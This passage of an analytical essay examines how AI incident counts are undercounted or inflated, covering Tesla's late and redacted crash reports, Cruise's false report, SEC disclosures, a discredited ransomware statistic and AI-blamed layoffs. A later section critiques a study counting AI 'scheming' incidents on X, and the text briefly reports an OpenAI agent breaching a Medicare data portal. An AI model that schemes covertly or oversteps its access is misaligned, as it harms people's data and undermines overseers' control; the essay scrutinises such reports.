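A company that knows of an event can still decide that the rule does not cover it, as with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and California's reporting threshold. The most serious open question about the crash reports concerns a collision that killed four people. In October 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not reported the crash, and cited a news article whose headline gave Tesla's claim that a drunk driver was to blame. Tesla had a duty to report only if the driver engaged or tried to engage the system in the 30 seconds before impact, and in that case the driver's drunkenness would not excuse the omission. Tesla's answer does not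 appear to be public.

Regulators can also change the reporting threshold, as NHTSA did in an amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025. The table lists the main changes, which FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) also describes.

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after notice | One day for a death; one or five days for other serious crashes | Five days for all serious crashes |
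| Level 2 crashes to report | Death, hospital treatment, a struck pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, air bag deployment or a towed vehicle | The same, except that towing alone no longer counts |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | No minimum damage | Damage above $1,000, or less if the vehicle crashed alone or struck another vehicle or object |
| Several companies involved | Each one reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
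| Nothing to report | Monthly filing anyway | No filing |

A Level 2 crash whose only consequence was a towed vehicle counted in May 2025 but not in July. Anyone comparing counts from before and after the change would first have to remove such crashes from the earlier data, which NHTSA now keeps in a separate archive. Companies also file fewer duplicates now, which would lower a count of reports even if the number of crashes stayed the same. Lambert's September 2026 article still lists towing as a trigger for Level 2 reports, so even close readers of the data can miss the change.

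The figures for automated driving systems have another break, because NHTSA used to sort crashes by the system a vehicle was equipped with and now sorts them by the system that was engaged. Companies had sometimes confused the two technologies on the form, and NHTSA was still working with them on corrections in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used the rise in self-driving crashes from 2024 to 2025 in their exposure adjustment, and all of these changes affect that comparison. The new damage threshold would have lowered the 2025 figure, while the corrections could have raised or lowered it.

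### Reporting late

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting on August 19, 2025 (*Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2025). The agency said it had identified numerous reports of crashes that had happened at least several months earlier. The order required Tesla to submit most of these reports within one or five days of receiving notice of the crash. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis.

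According to NHTSA, Tesla attributed this to a data collection problem that it had since fixed. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

NHTSA followed up in September with a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), that listed about 120 late reports by number. Several of the numbers form unbroken runs, such as 9709 to 9715, as batch filing would produce if the system numbers reports in order. The listed reports equal about 3% of the nearly 4,000 crashes that Tesla had reported by September 2026. That figure includes only reports NHTSA had flagged as late by the time of the letter and leaves out any crash that Tesla never reported.

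The agency asked Tesla when it first had notice of each crash, and requested a chronology of outages in the relevant databases and vehicle data feeds and details of faulty communication modules in some cars. It also asked what Tesla meant by "Internal Data Process Review", which some reports listed as the source of notice.

Answers to these questions would help show whether Tesla reported crashes late because of a fault or by choice. If the delays fall within the outages and affect fatal and minor crashes alike, Tesla's explanation is convincing. If Tesla already knew of some crashes from lawsuits or complaints, a fault in the vehicle data would not explain why it reported those late.

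In a revised letter of October 10, NHTSA said it understood that Tesla had begun processing "older data" after realising that some sources were not identifying crashes as intended. The agency asked whether Tesla had finished. Until it had, some crashes that Tesla would eventually report late would still have been missing from the data.

The two letters also differ in how they ask about crashes that Tesla might not have reported. NHTSA had received information about such crashes, in which customers said Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged. In September it told Tesla to list every reportable crash of this kind. In October it instead asked how Tesla handles customers' claims that Tesla's data do not support. The answer would show whether Tesla has a policy of discounting customers' accounts, but it would not identify any crashes Tesla left out.

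Tesla's deadline to reply moved from November 6 to November 21, 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding, penalty or closing notice by early December 2026. The audit is therefore good evidence that Tesla filed late, which Tesla conceded in its explanation, but weak evidence that it did so deliberately. NHTSA could still impose penalties for the old lapses, because the 2025 amendment left earlier versions of the order enforceable.

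Late filing affects the data even when it is unintentional. When a batch of late reports arrives, counts by submission date spike and counts by crash date rise for past months. NHTSA publishes the month of each crash and the date of the first report, so a user can measure the lag. A long lag does not by itself prove a violation, because the deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash.

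The repair may also have contributed to Tesla's record of 236 crashes in July 2026. Lambert found that the monthly figure had risen from 135 in March to 207 in May and 209 in June. All four months fall under the narrower 2025 rules, so the amendment cannot explain the rise. But if Tesla did fix its data collection, it probably records a larger share of crashes than it did before the audit, and a comparison with earlier years would overstate the growth in crashes.

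Delays are harder to assess when no rule sets a deadline. The Information Age article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". An August count of known breaches of Australian government systems would have missed this one.

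The gap of about three months includes both the time OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach and the time it took to tell the government, and only the second is a reporting delay. Anthropic gave the date on which it noticed its false tip to the Philadelphia police, and most of the gap in that case turned out to be a failure to detect the problem. Without the date on which OpenAI noticed the breach, nobody can tell whether the same is true of the Medicare case.

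### Withholding the details

A company can file a crash report on time and still keep most of what happened from the public. Under the crash order, it may claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. To redact the narrative, the company must bracket the words it considers confidential and send NHTSA a supporting letter and a certificate. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow.

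Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports in every year since 2019, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none of theirs. The 2019 start is odd because the order took effect only in 2021. According to Lambert, Tesla also redacts the other two fields in virtually every report, including its reports on the four fatal crashes of July 2026.

These percentages are Lambert's own count. NHTSA's summary report on Level 2 systems supports part of Lambert's account, but adds that multiple companies, not only Tesla, have requested confidentiality for the three fields. To repeat the count, a user can download the current and archived Level 2 files, which are public, keep the latest version of each report, group the reports by company and count the narratives with the phrase that replaces confidential text. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions*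 gives this phrase, which begins "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION". Because a company can redact part of a narrative, the user should also check whether any other text remains.

Tesla justifies its redactions by claiming that the information is legally confidential. The claim is somewhat plausible for the software version field, since a rival could perhaps learn something from crashes sorted by version. It is harder to accept for the crash narratives, nearly all of which Tesla redacts in full, because competitors with similar products publish theirs. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. The redactions do not mean that NHTSA has accepted Tesla's claim, because the agency keeps the text confidential while its chief counsel decides on the request.

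Redaction does not change the total, but it removes information needed to check it. Without the narrative, it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same crash, or whether the system contributed to it. Some companies enter the type of automation as "Unknown, see Narrative", and NHTSA leaves those reports out of its charts. If the narrative is also redacted, the public cannot work out where they belong. Journalists can still match some reports to local news stories using the unredacted fields. US medical device makers could once keep far more out of view by reporting injuries in summaries that did not appear in the public database.

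Comparing Tesla with Ford shows why one measure of openness is not enough. By Lambert's count, Ford hides almost nothing in the reports it files, but it learned of two fatal crashes weeks late. Tesla appears to detect far more crashes and publishes very little about them.

### Settling in confidence

Victims who settle often agree not to discuss the case, and companies have reasons to want secrecy. In April 2024, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla asked the court to keep the amount secret, arguing that other claimants might treat it as evidence of the company's liability and become harder to settle with.

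The settlement ended the case just before a trial at which Tesla's engineers and documents would have faced public scrutiny. The crash stayed on the record because the NTSB had already investigated it. An agreement reached before anyone sues, or in private arbitration, can hide the event itself.

The crash order partly prevents companies from using confidential settlements to hide crashes. A claim or demand gives the company notice, so it must report a crash that meets the criteria even if it later pays the victim to keep quiet. In its September letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked whether any unreported crash had gone to arbitration, mediation or court, but in October it no longer requested the list that included this information. Most other AI harms have no such reporting rule, so a confidential settlement can keep them out of incident counts completely.

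Settlements may also affect what companies tell investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to securities filings and found seven cases in which a company had warned of the relevant risk before the incident and dropped the warning afterwards. Four of the seven followed settled lawsuits. The researchers did not think the companies had removed the warnings in response to the incidents, and seven cases are too few to show a pattern.

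### Giving a false account

The best-documented false account came from Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, which staff already knew about.

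Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video and relied on it to convey what happened, that poor internet connections had interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. It blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators.

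California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the state's utilities commission later fined the company $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. That November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for deferred prosecution. The admission matters more than the law firm's view of Cruise's motives, because filing a false report to influence an investigation is strategic misreporting.

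Losing its permits and public trust cost Cruise far more than the fines, which total about $2.1 million. The company also recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, and GM later reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring the business.

Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging, so a count of crashes would have been correct while the recorded severity was wrong. The Department of Motor Vehicles discovered the omission because it heard about the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full video. Nothing in Cruise's filing would have revealed it.

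### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the US must also tell investors about important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Unlike crash reports, these filings cover every industry, so researchers have used them to look for missing AI incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or false information, and checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. For 950 of the 1,901 incidents they matched (50%), the company had not disclosed it at either point. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

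The matching favors the companies, because a general warning about inaccurate AI output counts as disclosure of a particular chatbot's false statement. If incidents and warnings were matched on only seven broad types of risk, 42% of incidents would still lack a disclosure. Even if a warning about any AI harm counted, 26% would lack one.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) asked the stricter question of whether an investor can identify the incident itself. They matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026 to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

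| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a resulting lawsuit, investigation or similar | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest. The count of four is somewhat uncertain. When the researchers reviewed the three cases in the second row, they moved one, about GM's OnStar Smart Driver programme, into the first. They also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows, looking for disclosures their search had missed, and found none. With a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

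The two studies support each other less than they seem to because both use the AI Incident Database, and a few large companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, account for most of the incidents in each.

The law doesn't require companies to disclose every AI incident, so we can't conclude that they conceal 98% or 99% of them. They must disclose only what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold their shares. Harm to other people counts only if it is likely to hurt the company's business. A chatbot giving one user dangerous advice may be a serious incident without affecting Alphabet's value.

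The pattern of disclosure fits this explanation. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which can lead to recalls, lawsuits and lost customers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to independent media. The same gap appears within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned in advance of the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms. A company trying to hide its liabilities would have more reason to leave out the system failures, because those are the incidents people sue over.

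Tesla had warned investors about the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, the highest share among the eight companies with the most disclosures. Amazon had done so before 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of its 72. One likely reason for the gap is that crashes involving driver assistance threaten Tesla's main business, while a single AI failure is small relative to Amazon's or Apple's. This makes it harder to rank companies by honesty.

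Chincholikar and Chawla's seven disclosed cases also involved money or formal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges as it wound down a business that used algorithms to buy and sell homes. The GM cases included the Cruise restructuring. Others concerned lawsuits and investigations. The filings did not specifically disclose any of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content, or any of the 57 errors by generative AI. This pattern is partly circular, because one of the study's two categories of disclosure consists of legal consequences.

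The explanation does not rule out that some companies left out real costs. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they cannot tell whether a missing incident was immaterial. Companies make the first judgement about materiality, and they have an interest in the answer. Chincholikar and Chawla did not find that more severe incidents were more likely to be disclosed, but with only seven disclosures they had a 23% chance of detecting even a threefold difference.

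Concealment is easier to investigate after a specific and costly event. In 845 cases, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in their filings both before and after an incident. They left the passage unchanged in 378 of these cases and made only unspecific edits in another 368. This is often harmless, because the warning still applies to the company's other systems. But a company can mislead investors if it presents a danger as hypothetical after it has already happened. To show that a company did this, an investigator would need evidence that the incident was important to the company's finances and that the people who wrote the filing knew about it.

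The filings are therefore a poor basis for estimating a recording rate. They also leave out most AI companies and deployers. Of the 9,001 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' full set, 6,771 involve no company registered with the SEC. The study did not cover OpenAI because it was a private company, though it was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents could be a model for a wider duty to report AI incidents. Since 2023 the SEC has required companies to report material cyber incidents on a dedicated part of a form, but it has no equivalent for AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, with examples such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require a company to compensate or otherwise help many customers. Most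 of these events cost a company or its customers money, so under this proposal companies could still leave out many harms to the wider public.

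## Looking for entries that overstate the harm

Most inflated counts contain few invented events. The table lists six common ways a count of mostly real events can overstate the harm.

| What raises the count | How it works | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wide definition | The list covers more than its title suggests | Read 20 random entries and see whether each one fits the word in the headline |
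| "Possible" becomes "caused" | Someone suspects that AI played a part, and the compiler records it as the cause | Look for evidence of AI's role in that event, not just for a link between AI and the people involved |
| Duplicates | Several posts, articles or lawsuits about one event each add one | Ask for both the number of reports and the number of distinct events |
| Solicited reports | A campaign group or law firm asks people to come forward | Compare the date of the appeal with the date of the rise |
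| Selected sample | Someone applies a rate found in an unusual group to everyone | Ask how cases got into the sample and what the denominator leaves out |
| Upgraded headline | Each retelling uses stronger words | Trace the figure to its first publication and compare the verbs |

Asking for cases is often the only way to find harms that victims keep private, so an appeal does not discredit the reports it brings in. But the appeal also raises the number of reports, an effect called stimulated reporting, so the difference between the totals before and after it is mostly due to the appeal.

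### The ransomware paper

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, two researchers at MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, and two employees of the security company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues). It attributed 80.83% of 2,811 attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", meaning criminal groups that use AI.

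The study labelled eight ransomware groups as AI users and counted all 2,272 of their attacks in 2024, whether or not AI was used in each one. One of the groups, LockBit, accounted for 815 of them. This method would have counted all 815 if a single LockBit member had used a chatbot once to edit an email.

The evidence for the labels is thin. For four of the eight groups, the paper's footnotes cite general profiles by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For two more, they cite security companies' accounts of individual attacks. The source for Akira is a web page warning that it was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is not evidence that it used AI in 2024. Only the source for FunkSec is plainly about a group already using AI, and FunkSec carried out 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total.

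The 2,811 attacks also don't cover all ransomware. That number exactly matches the 2024 total for ten groups in a table later in the paper, so 80.83% is a share of those ten groups' attacks. The table has 2023 figures too, so the calculation can be repeated for that year.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by the eight groups labelled as AI users | 2,262 | 2,272 |
| Attacks by the other two groups, Play and Medusa | 489 | 539 |
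| All ten groups | 2,751 | 2,811 |
| Share attributed to AI users | 82.2% | 80.8% |

The slight fall in the share does not show that criminals used AI less. Each group keeps the same label in both years, so the method could not detect a change in AI use. The heading of the paper's table also calls all ten groups "AI Associated", including Play and Medusa, which would make the share 100% if taken literally.

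Security researchers criticized the paper later in 2025. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, said the claim that they used AI was both unsupported and untrue. He also objected that the paper treated Emotet as AI-driven, though that malware had not existed for years. Researcher Marcus Hutchins laughed at the methodology. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

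Siegel and colleagues treated a correlation as a cause when they wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had increased by over 1,000% since 2022. They cited a press release from the security company SlashNext, which announced a 1,265% increase in all phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. SlashNext blamed generative AI for the increase, but its figure did not measure how many of the emails AI wrote.

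The main claim grew stronger as it spread, starting in the paper itself. The analysis attributed attacks to groups that use AI, but the executive summary stated that AI "drives" 80% of them. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025), from Siegel's own research group, stated that 80% of attacks "are now powered by AI". According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, MIT Sloan titled a blog post "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security trade site that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Readers of only these later versions could not have known that nobody had checked the individual attacks for AI.

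Safe Security stood to gain from a high number. Its *About Us* page advertises a product for managing cyber risks, including those from AI, and the paper urged companies to adopt AI-enabled defences. Techzine reported that the company was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. The claim about the board may be overstated, because Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* page lists Siegel as an adviser, not a director. The paper's title page identifies two authors as Safe Security employees but does not mention Siegel's role at the company.

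MIT Sloan took the paper down and said an update was under way. Siegel said its main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", which implies that the paper had not measured it. MIT Sloan also rewrote its blog post to remove the figure; the post is now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church). On December 1, 2026, about a year after the withdrawal, the research group, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, included neither the original paper nor a revision in the public list of publications on its *CAMS Research Framework* page.

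### The count of AI "scheming"

AI researchers say a system is "scheming" when it covertly pursues goals that differ from what its developers or users intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents that people posted on X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

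The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming, and was told to keep any doubtful ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and was told to choose the lower score when unsure. They kept posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event.

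| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Distinct incidents that scored 5 or more | 698 |
| Distinct incidents that scored 6 or more | 182 |
| Distinct incidents that scored 7 or more | 30 |

The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", and news reports repeated this. The posts had only passed a deliberately loose screen, and nobody checked that each one contained a transcript. The merging step did make the count more accurate, since the total would have been 28% higher without it.

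The total depends heavily on the pass mark. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (almost three-quarters) scored exactly 5. That score means that the post has clear evidence and that scheming or something related explains it better than an ordinary error would, but also that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. None of the totals in the table is the "true" one, but it is a mistake to cite 698 as the number of serious cases.

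To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared the model's scores with the experts' consensus. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. So the model scores posts much as an expert would. But like the model, the experts saw only the posts, so the test cannot show whether the events happened as described.

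The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour instead of drawing them at random, so the test does not measure how many of the 698 incidents are false entries. Only about 1 in 205 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed just 1 irrelevant post in 400, about half of the 895 posts with those scores would be false entries, and a test on 52 posts would probably miss an error that rare. An audit of 100 random incidents from the final list would be more informative, especially if the auditors asked each poster for the full log.

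"Scheming-related" is also broader than "scheming" because it includes behaviour that went against the user's wishes without any concealment. Some of the most costly cases may have been mistakes rather than scheming. In one, a stranger talked an AI agent into handing over about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions might explain the more severe harms, and that scheming is hard to establish in any individual case.

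### What the control for attention rules out

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32 days, 4.9 times as many. They compared this increase with two measures of attention. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

This control rules out the simplest alternative, that people were just posting more about scheming or complaining more about AI. It also makes a steady rate of scoring errors an unlikely explanation. Even if all 65 incidents in the first period were false entries, the same error rate would have produced about 112 in the last period, well short of the 319 recorded.

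However, the control would not detect a change in the kind of post people write, such as a rise in staged screenshots. The scoring model was meant to filter out jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but it used only what was in the post, and anyone can edit an image. If posts about rogue AI began to attract large audiences, fakes could have multiplied faster than ordinary discussion of the subject. The simplest check is to count incidents with shared chat links separately, because those links are hard to fake, and see whether they rose as fast as the total.

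The users also changed. Several widely used AI agents, which can act on files and accounts without step-by-step instructions, came out during the study. More people were therefore using AI systems that could do something unwanted, and many of them were developers who knew how to document it. The researchers had no usage figures, so they could not calculate incidents per task. If agent use also grew about fivefold, the systems' behaviour may not have changed. Following the same accounts throughout the study would reduce this problem, though their owners might also have used agents more.

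The choice of keywords could also affect the growth figure, even though the researchers used the same search for the incidents and for the 1.7-fold comparison. If people described a deleted file as a bug in October and as deception in March, a search for deception-related words would be more likely to find the March post. Repeating the search with different word lists would show how much the growth figure depends on the keywords. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models as possible causes of the growth, and do not claim to have separated them.

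Much of the coverage was less careful. Common Dreams, a US news site, reported that chatbots were "increasingly going rogue". The OECD's monitor also logged the study as a new AI incident, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The monitor's software classified 14 of the entry's 15 articles as describing actual harm, and the other as a hazard on the grounds that it reported no direct harm. Anyone who adds the study's 698 incidents to the monitor's total would therefore count the study itself as another incident.

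The monitor did the same in August with OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). This entry concerns a later count by the Loss of Control Observatory, which the AI Security Institute also funds. The Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double the June figure. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already found 319 in the 32 days to March 12. If both counts used the same method, incidents had roughly halved by June and then climbed back, so most of the "surge" comes from choosing June as the starting point. If the method changed, the figures are not comparable.

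Bordoloi, a columnist who criticized the study, calculated that the 698 incidents were about 0.4% of the screened posts and concluded that AI avoids scheming more than 99% of the time. That doesn't follow, because complaints on X are not a sample of all AI use. Bordoloi's suggestion to sample ordinary chats at random is much better, since it would provide the missing denominator.

### Job cuts blamed on AI

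Companies that use AI may themselves have a reason to exaggerate its effect on layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the job cuts that employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason given. It counted 1,206,374 cuts for 2025, and employers attributed 54,836 of them (4.5%) to AI. More than half of the AI cuts, 31,039, came in October alone, so the annual figure depends heavily on what a few employers said in one month.

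An executive who blames AI for layoffs can present them as modernisation, when they might otherwise have to admit to weak sales or past over-hiring. In January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected that some companies were doing this. It argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been growing faster. This evidence is indirect, since a modest number of real replacements would barely affect national productivity figures.

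Companies have less reason to tell a flattering story in legal filings. Since March 2025, New York's form for notifying the state of large layoffs has asked whether technology or automation contributed. By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked the box to say it had. This is some evidence against the claim that AI was already a leading cause of large layoffs in the state, though AI may still have played a part, because ticking the box could invite unwelcome questions.

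When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, "not right now at least", and attributed them to company culture. A count of AI job losses would have included all 14,000 cuts or none of them, depending on which statement the compiler used.

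The Challenger series can also miss losses to AI. It has a separate category for "technological update", which accounted for 20,219 cuts in the first seven months of 2025, about twice the 10,375 that employers explicitly attributed to AI. Some of the cuts in that category probably involved AI. The series also leaves out companies that stop hiring for work AI can now do. To check an individual claim, a user can ask which system took over the work, whether it was running before the layoffs, and whether the company later hired people for the same jobs.

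### How much of the inflation is deliberate

There is little evidence that advocates deliberately inflate AI harm counts. None of these cases includes an internal message, draft or admission showing that someone knowingly published a false figure. The ransomware paper comes closest to showing deliberate inflation, because a company with products to sell helped produce a figure with almost no support, and its academic partner then promoted it in stronger terms. This could have been marketing, but it could equally have been the work of people who were already convinced that AI was transforming cybercrime and did not check the evidence for each group.

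Honest alarm explains the scheming study better than an intent to mislead does. Shaffer Shane and colleagues published their scoring rules, the number of incidents at each score and several reasons to doubt their own trend, all of which someone trying to mislead would have had good reason to leave out. Their abstract is bolder than the rest of the paper, which is common in research but still misleads people who read only the abstract.

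The signs of a strategic motive are clearer for layoffs, where the suspects are employers rather than advocates. But a public explanation that flatters the company doesn't prove that it lied, since a layoff can have several causes and an executive may sincerely emphasise the one that sounds best.

However, nobody has investigated advocates as closely as NHTSA investigated Tesla. NHTSA could demand Tesla's records, but outsiders usually cannot see how a think tank or security vendor arrived at a number. The lack of evidence for deliberate inflation is therefore less reassuring than it would be after an audit.

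Advocates reply that undercounting is the larger error. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that their count of scheming-related incidents is almost certainly too low, because they searched only one platform, many users do not post about incidents, and employers often forbid staff to share transcripts. They also found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. Few fraud victims complain to the authorities, which suggests that other harms are undercounted too.

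This reply is strong for totals. Even if most of the 698 incidents were false entries, the real number across all platforms and private workplaces could easily be larger than 698. The reply is much weaker for shares and trends. Missing attacks could have moved the 80.83% in either direction, depending on which groups carried them out. If people had posted 1% of incidents in October and 5% in March, the count would have risen fivefold with no increase in the behaviour.

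## Working out how the two errors combine

One equation describes a count that misses some real incidents and includes some false ones:

*R* = *sN* + *F*

*R* is the number of entries in the count, *N* the number of real incidents, *s* the recording rate and *F* the number of false entries. If 1,000 incidents happened, the list caught 20% of them and 50 false entries got in, then *R* is 0.20 × 1,000 + 50, or 250. The equation is true by definition and makes no predictions, because every entry is either a real incident listed once or something that should not be there. A published count gives only *R*, so a user would also need to know *s* and *F* to work out *N*.

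Suppression lowers *s*, and inflation usually raises *F*. Stimulated reporting raises *s* when publicity prompts real victims to come forward, which makes the list more complete but its trend more misleading. If the same publicity also draws in mistaken reports, *F* rises too.

### A rise without more harm

The table starts with one year's count and gives two different explanations for the next year's.

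| | Real incidents (*N*) | Recording rate (*s*) | False entries (*F*) | Count (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 50 | 250 |
| Year 2, if only the reporting changed | 1,000 | 0.15 | 150 | 300 |
| Year 2, if only the harm grew | 1,200 | 0.20 | 60 | 300 |

In the middle row, companies have become better at keeping incidents quiet and somebody has started adding doubtful ones. The count rises by 20% although harm hasn't changed. The list now holds 150 real incidents instead of 200, and half its entries are false instead of a fifth. In the bottom row, harm did rise by 20%. Anyone who sees only the totals, 250 and 300, cannot tell these cases apart.

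Opposing sides could also both cite the middle row accurately, with a company saying that half the entries are false and a campaigner saying that the list misses 85% of the harm.

### A correct total with the wrong contents

Now suppose *N* is 1,000, *s* is 0.20 and *F* is 800. The count is 200 + 800, or 1,000. It equals the true number of incidents, although 80% of the entries are false and 80% of the real incidents are missing.

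The errors cancel like this only when *F* = (1 − *s*)*N*, meaning that there are as many false entries as missed incidents. Nothing pushes the two numbers towards each other. Missed incidents depend on whether victims complain, companies disclose and reporters notice. False entries depend on things like loose definitions and software that matches too easily. When the numbers do agree, it is by luck, and the luck doesn't extend to any breakdown of the total. Suppose that half the real incidents involve chatbots and half involve hiring tools, but chatbots get far more publicity:

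| | Real incidents | Real incidents listed | False entries | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 500 | 150 | 760 | 910 |
| Hiring tools | 500 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A regulator who divided a budget according to this list would spend ten times as much on chatbots as on hiring tools, though both cause the same number of incidents.

### What a trend needs

A flawed count gets the percentage change in harm right only if the recording rate and the false *share* of the list both stay the same, as they do in the bottom row of the Year 2 table. Keeping the number of false entries constant is not enough. Suppose that, for the list above, real incidents double to 2,000 while *s* stays at 0.20 and *F* at 800. The count rises only 20%, from 1,000 to 1,200, because the unchanging false entries dilute the growth. People often defend flawed counts by saying that they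 still get the trend right, but this count gets only the direction right.

In practice both errors often change, sometimes for the same reason. NCMEC's CyberTipline provides an example unrelated to AI. Online platforms sent it 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Between those years, Congress passed the REPORT Act, which made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and regards the new total as more realistic, which implies that *s* rose. *F* may have risen too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) reports that NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on trafficking and the online enticement of children.

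### What the 1.5 million contained

The hotline's count of AI-linked reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, and it contains both errors on a much larger scale. An entry is false only in relation to some claim, so a user has to choose the claim before applying the equation. Most readers took these figures to mean that offenders were using AI to make or alter abuse imagery.

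NCMEC published a breakdown of the 2025 total in March 2026 and has since revised it. Nearly all the figures are minimums, such as "more than 12,000".

| Reports in 2025 | First breakdown | Revised | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1,100,000 | Left out | No |
| Other companies' finds in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 | No |
| Users who made or possessed AI-generated material | 7,000 | 7,000 | Yes |
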